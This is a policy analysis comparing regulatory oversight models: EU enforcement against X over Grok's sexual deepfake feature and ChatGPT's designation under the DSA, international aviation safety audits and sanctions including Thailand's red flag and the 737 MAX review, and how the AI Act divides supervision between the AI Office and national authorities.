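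The French case is the broadest. Reuters' *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk's X* (2026) lists possible offences including complicity in possessing and distributing child abuse images, sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial. Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. In May the prosecutors asked investigating judges to place him, former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation.

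X may be able to contest some of these charges using a June 2026 judgment of the Court of Justice on French rules for two pornography sites based in Czechia. As Mondaq's *When Can Another EU Member State Regulate Your Online Service?* explains, the Court held that an EU country cannot apply its general rules on the conduct of online services to a service based in another EU country, even if those rules are part of its criminal law. It can still issue an order against a particular service. The judgment probably matters less for complicity in distributing child abuse images than for an offence aimed specifically at platform operators.

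### Who could have acted first, and who did

The Commission had the strongest emergency power, because it can impose interim measures in urgent cases. On 22 April 2024 it opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that paid users rewards for watching videos, and announced that it intended to suspend the rewards. The threat was enough, and TikTok suspended them itself within two days. The Commission also had an earlier reason to look at Grok, having asked X about the chatbot's antisemitic posts in September 2025. Yet it opened the image case four weeks after the feature's launch, and its list of enforcement actions shows no interim measures since.

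The Irish data protection regulator could also have moved quickly. In August 2024 it went to Ireland's High Court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed within days to suspend the practice. This time the regulator opened an ordinary inquiry, seven weeks after the feature appeared.

Both could argue that an emergency was harder to prove after X restricted the feature on 8 January. The argument has some force, since Hamburg lost its case against Facebook because it had not proved urgency. But X's restriction was only partial, and the Amsterdam court still saw a need for an order in late March.

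The Paris prosecutor was the first to open a case. According to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*, two members of parliament contacted the office on 2 January, and it added the images to its existing investigation the same day. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain itself. The restriction followed on 8 January, a day before Ofcom's deadline. Public anger and the threat of several investigations probably all contributed, so the restriction can't be attributed to any single authority. Outside Europe, Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so a day later.

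A Dutch court issued the first binding order in Europe after a charity sued. Jahangir's *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (2026) reports that the charity, Offlimits, which combats online sexual abuse, went to court because it found the regulators too slow. It won 87 days after the launch. The order prohibits X and xAI from producing such images in the Netherlands and bars Grok from X for as long as it can still make them. According to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026), three companies each face a penalty of €100,000 for every day they fail to comply, up to €10 million each.

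The court's order covers one country and the maximum penalty is small for a company of X's size, but the court only had to decide whether the images were unlawful and the need was urgent. The Commission has to prove that X's whole system for assessing risk was inadequate, which takes far longer. That finding would be more useful in the long run because it would also apply to the next feature. One part of the case should be quicker, because the Commission only has to establish whether X sent a special risk report before launching the feature. A separate early decision on that point would at least have settled whether Grok belongs in X's risk assessments.

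### Home-country bias and foreign pressure

The EU centralised supervision of the largest platforms partly because of dissatisfaction with Ireland's record on data protection. The Commission has no home country to favour, and the EU loses nothing if a company moves its headquarters from Dublin to Amsterdam. The Commission also has more staff for these cases than most national coordinators could afford.

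It is hard to test whether supervision from Brussels has made enforcement tougher, because no national regulator has applied the systemic-risk duties to a large platform. Ireland might have been more lenient with X, but nobody can show that. The Commission has, however, opened cases against platforms based in several member states and fined two that have their EU headquarters in Ireland.

The main objection is that the Commission also negotiates the EU's trade agreements, so a foreign government that dislikes a fine can use tariffs to put pressure on it. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Commission had delayed its decision on X during trade talks with the United States. Less than three weeks after the Commission fined X, the US State Department banned Thierry Breton, the former commissioner most closely associated with the DSA, from entering the country. In September 2026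 the Justice Department applied to support X's lawsuit against the fine, and a Commission spokesperson replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to legislate for its citizens (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*).

The timing of the decisions fits the claim that pressure caused some delay. The Commission fined X nearly 17 months after its preliminary findings, compared with 10 months for Temu and 13 for AliExpress, both Chinese-owned. X also received the smallest fine of the three. But its case was the first under a new law, which would have slowed it anyway. The companies had also broken different rules, so the difference in fines is weak evidence that pressure had an effect. The pressure did not stop enforcement, since the Commission opened the Grok case about a month after the ban on Breton.

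Moving these cases back to Ireland would not protect them from US pressure, because American technology companies pay a large share of Ireland's corporation tax and a single small country is easier to threaten than the whole EU. National coordinators do have the advantage that the DSA requires them to be independent of their governments. Nothing comparable separates the commissioners who decide on fines from those who negotiate over tariffs. An independent EU agency could provide that separation, but the Court's limits on delegating discretion to agencies would make it hard to give one the Commission's full powers.

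On balance, the case for central supervision is still stronger. Home-country bias affects every case a national regulator handles, while trade pressure mostly affects cases against companies with a powerful government behind them. But those are often the largest companies, and they include nearly all the leading AI developers. Fixed deadlines for moving from preliminary findings to a decision would reduce the risk from trade pressure, because everyone would notice if the Commission postponed a case until trade talks were over.

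### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026), it was the first AI chatbot to come under the DSA's strictest rules. In early November it was still the only AI chatbot with its own entry on the Commission's list. OpenAI had reported 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation.

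The decision took a long time because the DSA does not mention chatbots. The law was written for services that find or host other people's content, whereas a chatbot writes its own answers. OpenAI had already reported about 120 million users in October 2025, far above the threshold. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reasoned that ChatGPT resembles a search engine because it can direct users to websites. The source added that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is. OpenAI has until January 2027 to make ChatGPT comply, about 15 months after it reported the user figure.

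OpenAI's EU establishment is in Ireland, so Coimisiún na Meán will assist the Commission. The AI Act will also give the Commission's AI Office a role in supervising AI systems inside designated services.

A national coordinator supervises a chatbot with fewer than 45 million EU users if the chatbot counts as a platform or search engine. A company with no EU establishment must appoint a legal representative in one member state, as the games platform Roblox did in the Netherlands. If it appoints nobody, every member state can act against it. Italy's regulator already had that kind of authority over DeepSeek under data protection law, but could not make the company comply.

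## Civil aviation: international audits of national regulators

Civil aviation oversight relies on each country's power to refuse landing to foreign airlines it distrusts. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits national regulators and publishes the results. When a regulator does badly, other governments decide the consequences for its country's airlines. Some proposals for overseeing advanced AI would copy this system.

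### Who certifies and who audits

The 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, leaves certification to its member states, which now number 193. The country where an aircraft's manufacturer is based certifies the design, the country that registers the aircraft certifies it as airworthy, and an airline's home country issues its operating certificate. Other members must recognise airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences if the rules behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. The audits help other countries judge whether a regulator meets those standards.

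ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, fine an airline or withdraw a certificate. A government that does not want to follow an ICAO standard can notify ICAO that the national rules differ. ICAO also needs a country's cooperation to audit it. In a working paper for its assembly, ICAO (2025) reported that countries had postponed ten activities of the safety audit programme between 2022 and 2024, and complained that many requests to postpone came very late.

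### How an audit works

An audit covers eight areas: legislation, the organisation of the regulator, personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation services and aerodromes. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, auditors work through a standard list of questions, 790 in the edition used from 2022 to 2024, and leave out those that do not apply, such as questions about aircraft design in a country that builds no aircraft. The score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer.

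The country has to supply the evidence for each audit question. If ICAO cannot get enough evidence, it marks the question unsatisfactory until the country has fixed every deficiency and ICAO has verified the fixes. Each question has the same weight, so an outdated procedure can lower the overall score as much as a failure to inspect airlines. ICAO now also calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety.

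The average score across the 159 countries in ICAO's comparison was 68.67% at the end of 2024, up from 62.47% ten years earlier. (The assembly paper gives 67.71% for the same date.) On average, countries scored higher on having an adequate aviation law (78.3%) than on continuing surveillance of the industry (63.1%) or resolving the safety problems they found (57.1%). Of the eight areas, airworthiness had the highest average, 82.5%, and accident investigation the lowest, 56.1%.

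Scores can go out of date. ICAO carried out only about 40 audits in those three years, some limited in scope, and at that pace it would need well over a decade to visit every member. It had never audited Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu or Yemen. When it compared successive audits of the same countries, 50 scores had risen, by 21 points on average, and 39 had fallen, by 15. ICAO sees this as a sign that audits help, but such large changes also make an old score a poor guide to how well a regulator works today.

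The most serious finding is a "significant safety concern". ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* explains that this means the country is not providing enough oversight to ensure that ICAO's standards are applied, though it does not necessarily indicate a deficiency in any airline or aircraft. ICAO first notifies the government, then puts a red flag beside the country's name on its public website if the concern persists. At the end of 2024, nine concerns remained unresolved in six countries: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

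### Thailand's red flag

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015. According to TTG Asia's *Thai trade fears impact of ICAO audit failure, calls for action*, it was the first audit in a decade. Thai tourism was growing quickly, and the regulator had too few trained staff to supervise the airlines. The most serious problems concerned how the regulator issued operating certificates. Thai Airways, quoted by ch-aviation, said ICAO first gave notice of a significant safety concern on 13 February.

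Other governments acted before ICAO said anything publicly. The Jakarta Post (2015) reported on 27 March that ICAO had informed governments the week before and that Japan had already blocked new flights from Thailand. South Korea and China soon also stopped Thai airlines from flying charters and new routes. The restrictions came during the Thai new year travel season. The head of Thailand's aviation department said in Malay Mail (2015) that about 100 charter flights to Japan were cancelled and that airlines refunded or changed some 30,000 tickets. ICAO published the red flag on 18 June, after Thailand had missed its deadline to resolve the concerns.

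The government broke up the old aviation department and created a new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand, which began recertifying the country's airlines from scratch. Experts from the British regulator's consultancy arm helped with this from April 2016. ICAO's auditors returned on 20 September 2017 to check what Thailand had done about 33 concerns. According to the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand's *Thailand red flag lifted* (2017), ICAO removed the flag on 6 October, when 11 airlines had received new certificates and others were still waiting.

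The economic damage was smaller than the first weeks suggested. Scheduled flights continued, and by December 2015 the research arm of a Thai bank called the effect on the industry "mild and limited" (SCB EIC, 2015). Thai airlines could not add flights to Japan, South Korea, Indonesia or the United States, but they could grow elsewhere, and an audit by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had gone well. The restrictions mainly hurt airlines that had planned to expand, such as the new low-cost carrier NokScoot. Investors still cared about the restrictions, and shares in Thai airlines rose sharply when the flag was removed (The Star, 2017).

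The pressure worked even though the losses were modest, probably because tourism is important to Thailand and the airlines had a clear interest in a stronger regulator. Airlines can lose routes if their home regulator is lenient, whereas car and crypto companies can gain from leniency.

### American ratings and the European ban list

Thailand's neighbours made their own decisions about its airlines. The United States and the EU have standing procedures for making such decisions, and theirs matter most because so many airlines want to fly to both.

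The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began assessing foreign regulators after a foreign airliner crashed near New York in 1990. It puts a country in Category 1 if its regulator meets ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it does not. According to the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer inspection, but cannot add or change any. Airlines that do not yet fly there cannot start unless they hire aircraft and crew from an airline with an adequate regulator. They also cannot sell seats under a US airline's flight numbers.

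India's experience shows how an ICAO finding can lead to an American one. ICAO raised two significant safety concerns there in December 2012 and confirmed in August 2013 that India had resolved them. But the concerns had prompted the FAA to make its own assessment, according to ETV Bharat's *FAA Completes Audit Of India's Aviation Safety Oversight Standards* (2026). The FAA audited the Indian regulator in September 2013 and downgraded India in January 2014, mainly because the regulator had too few full-time flight operations inspectors. India regained Category 1 in April 2015.

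The FAA audited India again from 16 to 20 November 2026, and the result will take months. Before the audit, the Indian regulator had carried out two rounds of airline inspections, with particular attention to Air India and IndiGo, and planned a third, according to Hindustan Times' *US FAA to assess India's aviation safety oversight*. The prospect of a downgrade evidently prompts inspections, but inspections just before an audit are little evidence of how well the regulator oversees airlines in the years between audits.

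The EU's list, which dates from 2006, is harsher because it bans airlines from flying to, from or over the EU. Acting on the advice of a committee of national experts, the Commission can ban a single airline or every airline certified by a country whose regulator it considers inadequate. After the June 2026 update, the list banned 154 airlines, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*. Of these, 126 came from 16 countries with inadequate oversight and 22 from Russia, and the EU had banned the other six individually.

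The European Commission banned Air Tanzania in December 2024 and extended the ban to every Tanzanian airline in June 2025, citing shortages of qualified staff and poor supervision. TanzaniaInvest's *EU Ban on 34 Tanzania Airlines Remains in Place* notes that the individual airlines had not necessarily failed a safety assessment. A careful airline can therefore be banned for its regulator's failings, which is unfair to the airline but puts pressure on the government. EASA has set aside €2 million to help Tanzania improve and sent a team there in September 2026.

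An ICAO concern doesn't automatically lead to either sanction, and the United States and the EU often disagree. The table compares ICAO's list at the end of 2024, the FAA's April 2025 ratings from *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), and the EU's list of June 2026.

| Country | Unresolved ICAO concern | US rating | EU ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Congo | Yes | Not rated | All airlines |
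| Liberia | Yes | Not rated | All airlines |
| Russia | Yes | Category 2 | 22 airlines |
| Zimbabwe | Yes | Not rated | One airline |
| Bhutan | Yes | Not rated | None |
| Ecuador | Yes | Category 1 | None |
| Suriname | No | Category 1 | All airlines |
| Venezuela | No | Category 2 | One airline |
| Bangladesh | No | Category 2 | None |

Some of these differences may be due to timing, since the EU banned Suriname's airlines two months after the US list appeared. But the three bodies also examine different things at different times, and neither the FAA nor the Commission has to follow ICAO. Thailand had to satisfy each separately, and the FAA returned it to Category 1 only in April 2025, seven and a half years after ICAO removed the red flag.

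### The Boeing 737 MAX

These sanctions work against weak regulators in countries that need access to large foreign markets. They gave no protection when the regulator at fault was the FAA, which most of the world relied on for the safety of Boeing's aircraft.

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could move the tail's stabiliser to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In both accidents a faulty reading triggered it repeatedly, and the pilots lost control.

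The FAA had delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing. US law allows the agency to authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs and approve documents on its behalf, because it could not employ enough specialists to examine every part of an airliner. The US transport department's inspector general later found that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans for the MAX at the start of the project, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6. Key FAA staff did not know about the change. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, leading the agency to leave the system out of its report on pilot training.

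Other authorities had relied largely on the FAA's findings when they approved the MAX. EASA approved it in March 2017, the same month as the FAA. Under the agreement between the EU and the United States, each side checks mainly the new or unusual features when validating the other's approvals and accepts the other's findings on the rest. This avoids much duplicated work, but it depends on the home authority knowing which features are new. The FAA did not fully understand how MCAS had changed, so it could not have warned other authorities.

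After the second crash, other regulators stopped relying on the FAA within days. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the EU on 12 March, while the FAA still maintained that it was safe to fly. The FAA grounded it on 13 March.

The FAA then invited nine foreign authorities, including those of China, Brazil, Canada and the EU, to examine how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. The group, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, also included experts from the US space agency NASA and was chaired by a former head of the US accident investigation board. Its October 2019 report found that Boeing had described MCAS piecemeal to separate groups of officials, so nobody at the FAA had evaluated the system as a whole. The FAA knew too little about it to judge Boeing's work independently. The reviewers also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who were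 acting for the FAA.

This unusually frank peer review led to 12 recommendations. It took place only because the FAA asked for it, after 346 people had died. ICAO's audits were unlikely to reveal the problem, because they test whether a regulator has suitable laws, staff and procedures, and the FAA had all of these.

EASA told the European Parliament in September 2019 that it would approve the MAX's design changes itself, without delegating any of that work to the FAA, and would review other parts of the flight controls too. Its pilots flew their own tests a year later. The FAA let the MAX return to service on 18 November 2020, and EASA followed on 27 January 2021 with a few conditions of its own. One allowed pilots to switch off a warning device that had distracted the crews in the accidents. The second assessment therefore added ten weeks, which was easy to justify given the risk of relying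 again on a regulator that had just missed the fault. Repeating it for every aircraft would be much harder to justify, and EASA still accepts many FAA findings.

### Handing oversight to EASA

Within the EU, EASA certifies aircraft designs, but national regulators still certify and supervise most airlines. Article 64 of Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the EU's main aviation safety law, lets a government ask EASA to take over certification, oversight and enforcement for some or all of the organisations and aircraft it is responsible for. EASA may agree only if it has the resources to do the work effectively. If it agrees, it replaces the country as the responsible authority. A government can also transfer tasks to another member state. Article 65 gives companies a similar option, so an airline with a large part of its staff and facilities outside its home country can ask to come under EASA.

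The low-cost airline group Wizz Air is the best-known example. EASA took over responsibility for its Hungarian airline's certificate, and in 2022 certified its new airline in Malta. Wizz Air has aircraft and crews in many countries, so a small national regulator would have struggled to follow its operations. Governments have otherwise rarely used the option, and mostly for particular companies rather than a whole industry.

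Voluntary transfer suits a regulator that knows it lacks staff or expertise. It avoids the accusation that comes with a takeover and makes clear who is responsible. But a government that values its control over a local airline, or sees nothing wrong with its own supervision, is unlikely to request a transfer.

### Why countries accept this

Governments guard their airspace closely, yet they let foreign auditors inspect their regulators and publish the results. One reason is that accidents are visible. A crash makes news worldwide within hours, flight recorders preserve much of the evidence, and ICAO's rules let the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft take part in the investigation. A government that had ignored a published warning would struggle to explain itself after a crash. Mass harm from misused data or a faulty emission control, by contrast, can go unnoticed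 for years.

Countries also grant landing rights to foreign airlines in return for landing rights for their own, usually under agreements that let either side demand adequate safety oversight. The host country has a strong incentive to check that oversight because its residents are on board and its towns are under the flight path. Blocking a foreign airline also does the host little harm. A country can therefore use a ban to shield its own airlines from competition, but common ICAO standards make it harder to invent a safety objection.

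Aviation technology is also mature. Regulators have learned from decades of accident reports what competent oversight requires, so they can agree on hundreds of audit questions. This agreement is less useful for a new feature such as MCAS, where the hard part is recognising the danger.

The system's pressure on a country still depends on how much that country has to lose. Thailand rebuilt its regulator and had its red flag removed in under three years. Kyrgyzstan needed 20 years to get off the EU's list, and its regulator suspended the certificates of five of its 12 airlines as part of the effort, according to ch-aviation. The Democratic Republic of the Congo was on the first list in 2006 and is still there. Its airlines have few flights to Europe to win back, and they can keep flying domestically under the same regulator.

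## The EU AI Act: which authority supervises a frontier developer

The EU decides who supervises an online platform mainly by how many users it has. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the choice of supervisor also depends on who trained the underlying model, who built the product, and what the customer does with it. The Commission can therefore supervise a frontier developer's own chatbot while national authorities supervise the companies that build on the same model.

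### How the Act divides the work

The Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and companies can build it into many products. An AI system is a product, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A provider is a company that places a model or system on the market, and a deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its work.

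The Commission alone enforces the duties on model providers, through its AI Office. Providers must document their models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. Under *Article 88*, reproduced by activeMind.legal, national authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers over models, but the article sets no deadline for an answer.

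In July 2026, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI changed which authority supervises AI systems. The European Parliament passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 75* makes the AI Office the only supervisor of an AI system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group made both. It is also the only supervisor of AI that is, or is part of, a very large platform or search engine under the DSA. ChatGPT falls under the AI Office on both grounds. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

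The reference to company groups prevents a developer from changing its chatbot's supervisor by moving the chatbot to a sister company. It also makes clear that the AI Office would handle another case like Grok's. From 2 December 2026, the amending law bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, if that is the system's purpose or if it foreseeably produces them and lacks adequate safeguards. The AI Office is responsible for enforcing the ban against Grok both on X and in the separate app, which Britain's online safety regulator could not reach.

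The same-provider rule has four exceptions, which leave the following systems with national authorities:

- systems related to products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, machinery and aircraft;
- safety systems in critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply and road traffic;
- systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)";
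- systems used in the administration of justice.

The condition in the third exception looks like a drafting slip. Article 74(6) covers only financial institutions, so on a literal reading the exception would never apply to a police force. This matters little in practice, because police forces rarely train general-purpose models. None of the four exceptions applies to the separate rule on very large platforms and search engines.

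National market surveillance authorities supervise the remaining systems and nearly all deployers, an arrangement that Marcelin calls a "hybrid enforcement model". One country can have several such authorities. The European Commission's *Article 74* normally assigns AI in regulated products to the authorities that already check those products, and AI in financial services to financial supervisors. Each authority supervises its own market and can act against a system sold there, wherever the provider is established. The Act therefore has no equivalent of the lead authority in data protection, and a host authority does not have to wait for a home authority to draft a decision.

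### An example with one model and several products

Suppose a developer sells access to its model and also offers its own assistant. An employer uses the assistant to screen job applicants. A start-up builds a rival screening tool on the model, a bank builds a credit-scoring tool on it, and a manufacturer puts the developer's system into a medical device.

Hiring and credit scoring are high-risk uses under the Act, so they carry extra duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. According to the amending law on EUR-Lex, the duties start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The table shows who will supervise whom once these duties apply.

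| Who | Role | Supervisor | Required cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, for the model | Model provider | AI Office | National authorities must assist the AI Office |
| Developer, for the assistant | System provider | AI Office | National authorities must assist; the AI Office must notify them before a ban |
| Employer using the assistant | Deployer, possibly also provider | National market surveillance authority | Must evaluate the assistant with the AI Office if it suspects a breach |
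| Start-up | System provider | National market surveillance authority | AI Office must help with missing model information |
| Start-up's customers | Deployers | National market surveillance authority | Same as for the start-up |
| Bank | System provider and deployer | National financial supervisor | AI Office must help with model information; findings relevant to the bank's soundness go to the ECB |
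| Device manufacturer | System provider | National medical device authority | AI Office must help with model information |
| Hospital using the device | Deployer | National medical device authority | Same as for the manufacturer |

Supervision is most difficult when the developer sells the assistant to employers for hiring. The employer is then a deployer and answers to its national authority, while the developer answers to the AI Office for the same product. If the assistant ranks women lower than equally qualified men, the cause may be poor testing by the developer or careless use by the employer, and neither authority can investigate both companies on its own. Article 75 therefore requires the two authorities to evaluate the assistant together when it can be used directly for a high-risk purpose and the national authority has good reason to think it breaks the rules. A national equality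 body that wants to investigate can obtain documents about the assistant through the market surveillance authority if it needs them for its own work.

If the developer offers only a general assistant and the employer decides on its own to screen applicants with it, the employer becomes the provider. Article 25 assigns that role to whoever turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one, and it brings duties that the employer is poorly equipped to meet. The developer normally has to help with documentation, known faults and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A line in the terms of service may be enough, and most developers would have good reason to include it.

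It is also less clear who supervises the employer in that situation. The AI Office is responsible when "the same provider" developed both the model and the system. The employer is now the provider, but it developed neither. The national authority is probably responsible, because the introduction to the amending law leaves outside deployers under national supervision. Still, the AI Office and the national authority could each argue that the other is responsible.

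The start-up's position is clearer. Its national authority has full access to the documents and data sets used to develop the screening tool. The authority can also demand the source code if it needs the code to judge whether the tool complies and other tests have not been enough. But the start-up has never seen most of the data behind the model. It must have a written agreement with the developer on what information and technical access it will get, and since July breaching this requirement can lead to a fine. Because the requirement is outside the chapter on models, a national authority may be able to enforce it against the developer. The start-up can also complain to the Commission that the developer has broken the rules on models, through a channel described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

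The financial supervisor would oversee the bank even without the third exception, because the bank did not train the model. A country can choose a different authority if it ensures coordination with the financial supervisor. If the bank bought a finished credit scorer from the developer, the AI Office would supervise the developer as provider, and the financial supervisor would supervise only the bank's use. Different authorities could therefore check how the software was made for two banks with nearly identical credit scorers.

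The product exception applies to the medical device even if the same developer made both the model and the system. The national device authority supervises the system, and the procedures in medical device law replace the Act's own where they give equivalent protection. The AI Office still supervises the model inside the system.

### Requests between the AI Office and national authorities

A national authority that suspects a company supervised by the AI Office of a breach can ask the office to look into it. The request must name the company, describe the facts and the provisions it may have broken, and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for the suspicion. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. If it opens a case, it must report major developments and the outcome. No such deadline applied when Poland asked the Commission to fine Meta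 under the DSA.

Four months is still a long time if the harm continues. Grok's image feature was public for less than two weeks before X restricted it. The deadline also applies only to the decision whether to act, not to the investigation.

A different procedure applies when a national authority cannot finish examining a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model. If the authority has made every appropriate effort to get the information, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it. The AI Office must then supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The authority examining the start-up's tool would probably use this procedure often. The procedure's weakness is that the AI Office decides what is relevant, although the national authority knows more about the tool and the suspected fault.

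The AI Office must notify a national authority before it bans, restricts or recalls a system in that authority's country, but the authority cannot veto the decision. The notice requirement does not cover models. If the Commission made the developer withdraw its model, the start-up's tool and the bank's credit scorer might stop working too, but Article 75 does not require the Commission to warn their supervisors.

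National authorities must help the AI Office with inspections on their territory and can carry them out on its behalf. If a case involves a public authority's data or AI system, the national market surveillance authority must assist. The Commission and national authorities can propose joint investigations of a type of high-risk system that presents a serious risk in at least two countries.

### Incident reports and expert alerts

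The product determines which authority receives a report of a serious incident. The provider of a high-risk system normally reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). That authority must take appropriate measures within seven days and follow the EU's general procedures for notifying other authorities about dangerous products (activeMind.legal, *Article 73*). If a provider already reports incidents under equivalent rules, as some financial firms do, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

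If the AI Office supervises the high-risk system, the provider sends the report to the AI Office instead, within the same seven-day limit. The AI Office forwards the relevant information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is located. For many American developers, that country is Ireland. If the assistant harmed applicants in Poland, Article 75 would require the AI Office to inform the Irish authority but not the Polish one. Poland may learn of the case through the EU's general alert procedures, but sending the report directly to the country where people were harmed would make more sense.

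Providers of models with systemic risk must separately report serious incidents to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities, under a rule quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. If a fault in the developer's model caused serious harm through the start-up's tool, the start-up might therefore report to a national authority and the developer to the AI Office. The developer may know only about the model's behaviour and the start-up only about the harm, so someone has to compare the reports.

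A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also warn the AI Office. The Commission had appointed them for two-year terms by early June 2026, as ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported. The panel can issue a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. An alert must identify the provider's contact point and set out the facts and reasons, including anything relevant that the panel has found on its own initiative.

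An alert does not oblige the Commission to act. Under the binding text in the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Commission "may" use its powers after informing the AI Board, a committee of member state representatives, although the Act's non-binding introduction, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, refers to alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations". The panel still gives the AI Office a source of expertise independent of the developer, and ignoring a warning that proved correct would embarrass the office.

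### Powers and fines

For models, the Commission can demand documents, test the model, require measures to reduce risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the Commission, describes technical dialogues with developers as the Commission's "first tool of choice". The Commission keeps its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. This approach is sensible when a developer wants to comply and the rules are new. It also carries a risk of regulatory capture, and outsiders cannot judge how demanding the AI Office has been.

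The AI Office has all the powers of a market surveillance authority, and some extra ones, over the systems it supervises. It can enter business premises, copy records, question staff, seal rooms and order a company to preserve documents, with police help if the company resists. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check whether the inspection is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether it is needed. The AI Office can also accept a company's promises to change its conduct, make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks its promises or gave misleading information.

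These inspections cover only premises in the EU, so if a developer's researchers and computers are in California, inspectors would mostly find lawyers and sales staff. The powers to demand information and access will therefore be more useful, provided the company answers truthfully.

The AI Office is also responsible for pre-sale testing of certain high-risk systems that need outside certification, mainly biometric ones such as emotion recognition. It delegates the testing to specialist bodies and can end a delegation immediately if a body does the work badly. The developer pays the testing body, as carmakers do, but the Commission assigns the work.

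The European Commission's *Article 101* gives the maximum fines for models, and Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* summarises the Article 99 maximums for systems. For a large company, the limit is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of worldwide annual turnover. The last column shows the limit for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion.

| Breach | Maximum fine | With €20 billion turnover |
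|---|---|---|
| Model: breaking the rules, withholding information or giving false information | €15 million or 3% | €600 million |
| System: a banned practice | €35 million or 7% | €1.4 billion |
| System: most other breaches, including refusal to obey an order | €15 million or 3% | €600 million |
| System: false, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | €200 million |

Before the Commission can fine a model provider, it must show the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. It must also find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Small companies face the lower of the two limits on fines, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would face a maximum fine of €60,000 for most breaches.

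The fines for systems give developers an incentive to mislead the regulator rather than refuse to answer. A developer that defies a formal order for information about its assistant risks a fine of up to 3% of turnover, but one that sends a misleading answer risks only up to 1%. For models, the limit is 3% in both cases, which is a better rule. Daily penalties partly make up for the lower fine for misleading answers about systems, because the AI Office can use them to force a company to answer correctly and completely. They can reach 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for the developer in the table.

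Fines imposed by the AI Office go to the EU budget, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase them. National governments set their own penalties within the limits in Article 99, so the start-up could pay more for the same breach in one country than in another.

### Gaps in the amended law

If the AI Office declines a case, a national authority can do little about it. The AI Office keeps exclusive responsibility, so the national authority cannot take the case over. Article 75 also gives national authorities no emergency power like the one Norway's regulator used against Meta under data protection law.

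A refusal by the Commission does not bind authorities that enforce other laws, because it is not a finding that the company obeyed the law. A data protection regulator could still investigate the assistant under the GDPR, but a breach that only the AI Act covers would go unpunished. A government might sue the Commission for failing to act, although the EU courts usually leave the Commission wide discretion over which cases to pursue. The infringement procedure would not help, since it applies only to breaches by member states.

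Unlike the data protection board, the AI Board only advises, so it cannot overrule the AI Office. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Board has one representative per member state and can issue opinions and recommendations, including on the scientific panel's alerts. The AI Office attends the Board's meetings without a vote, but it provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda.

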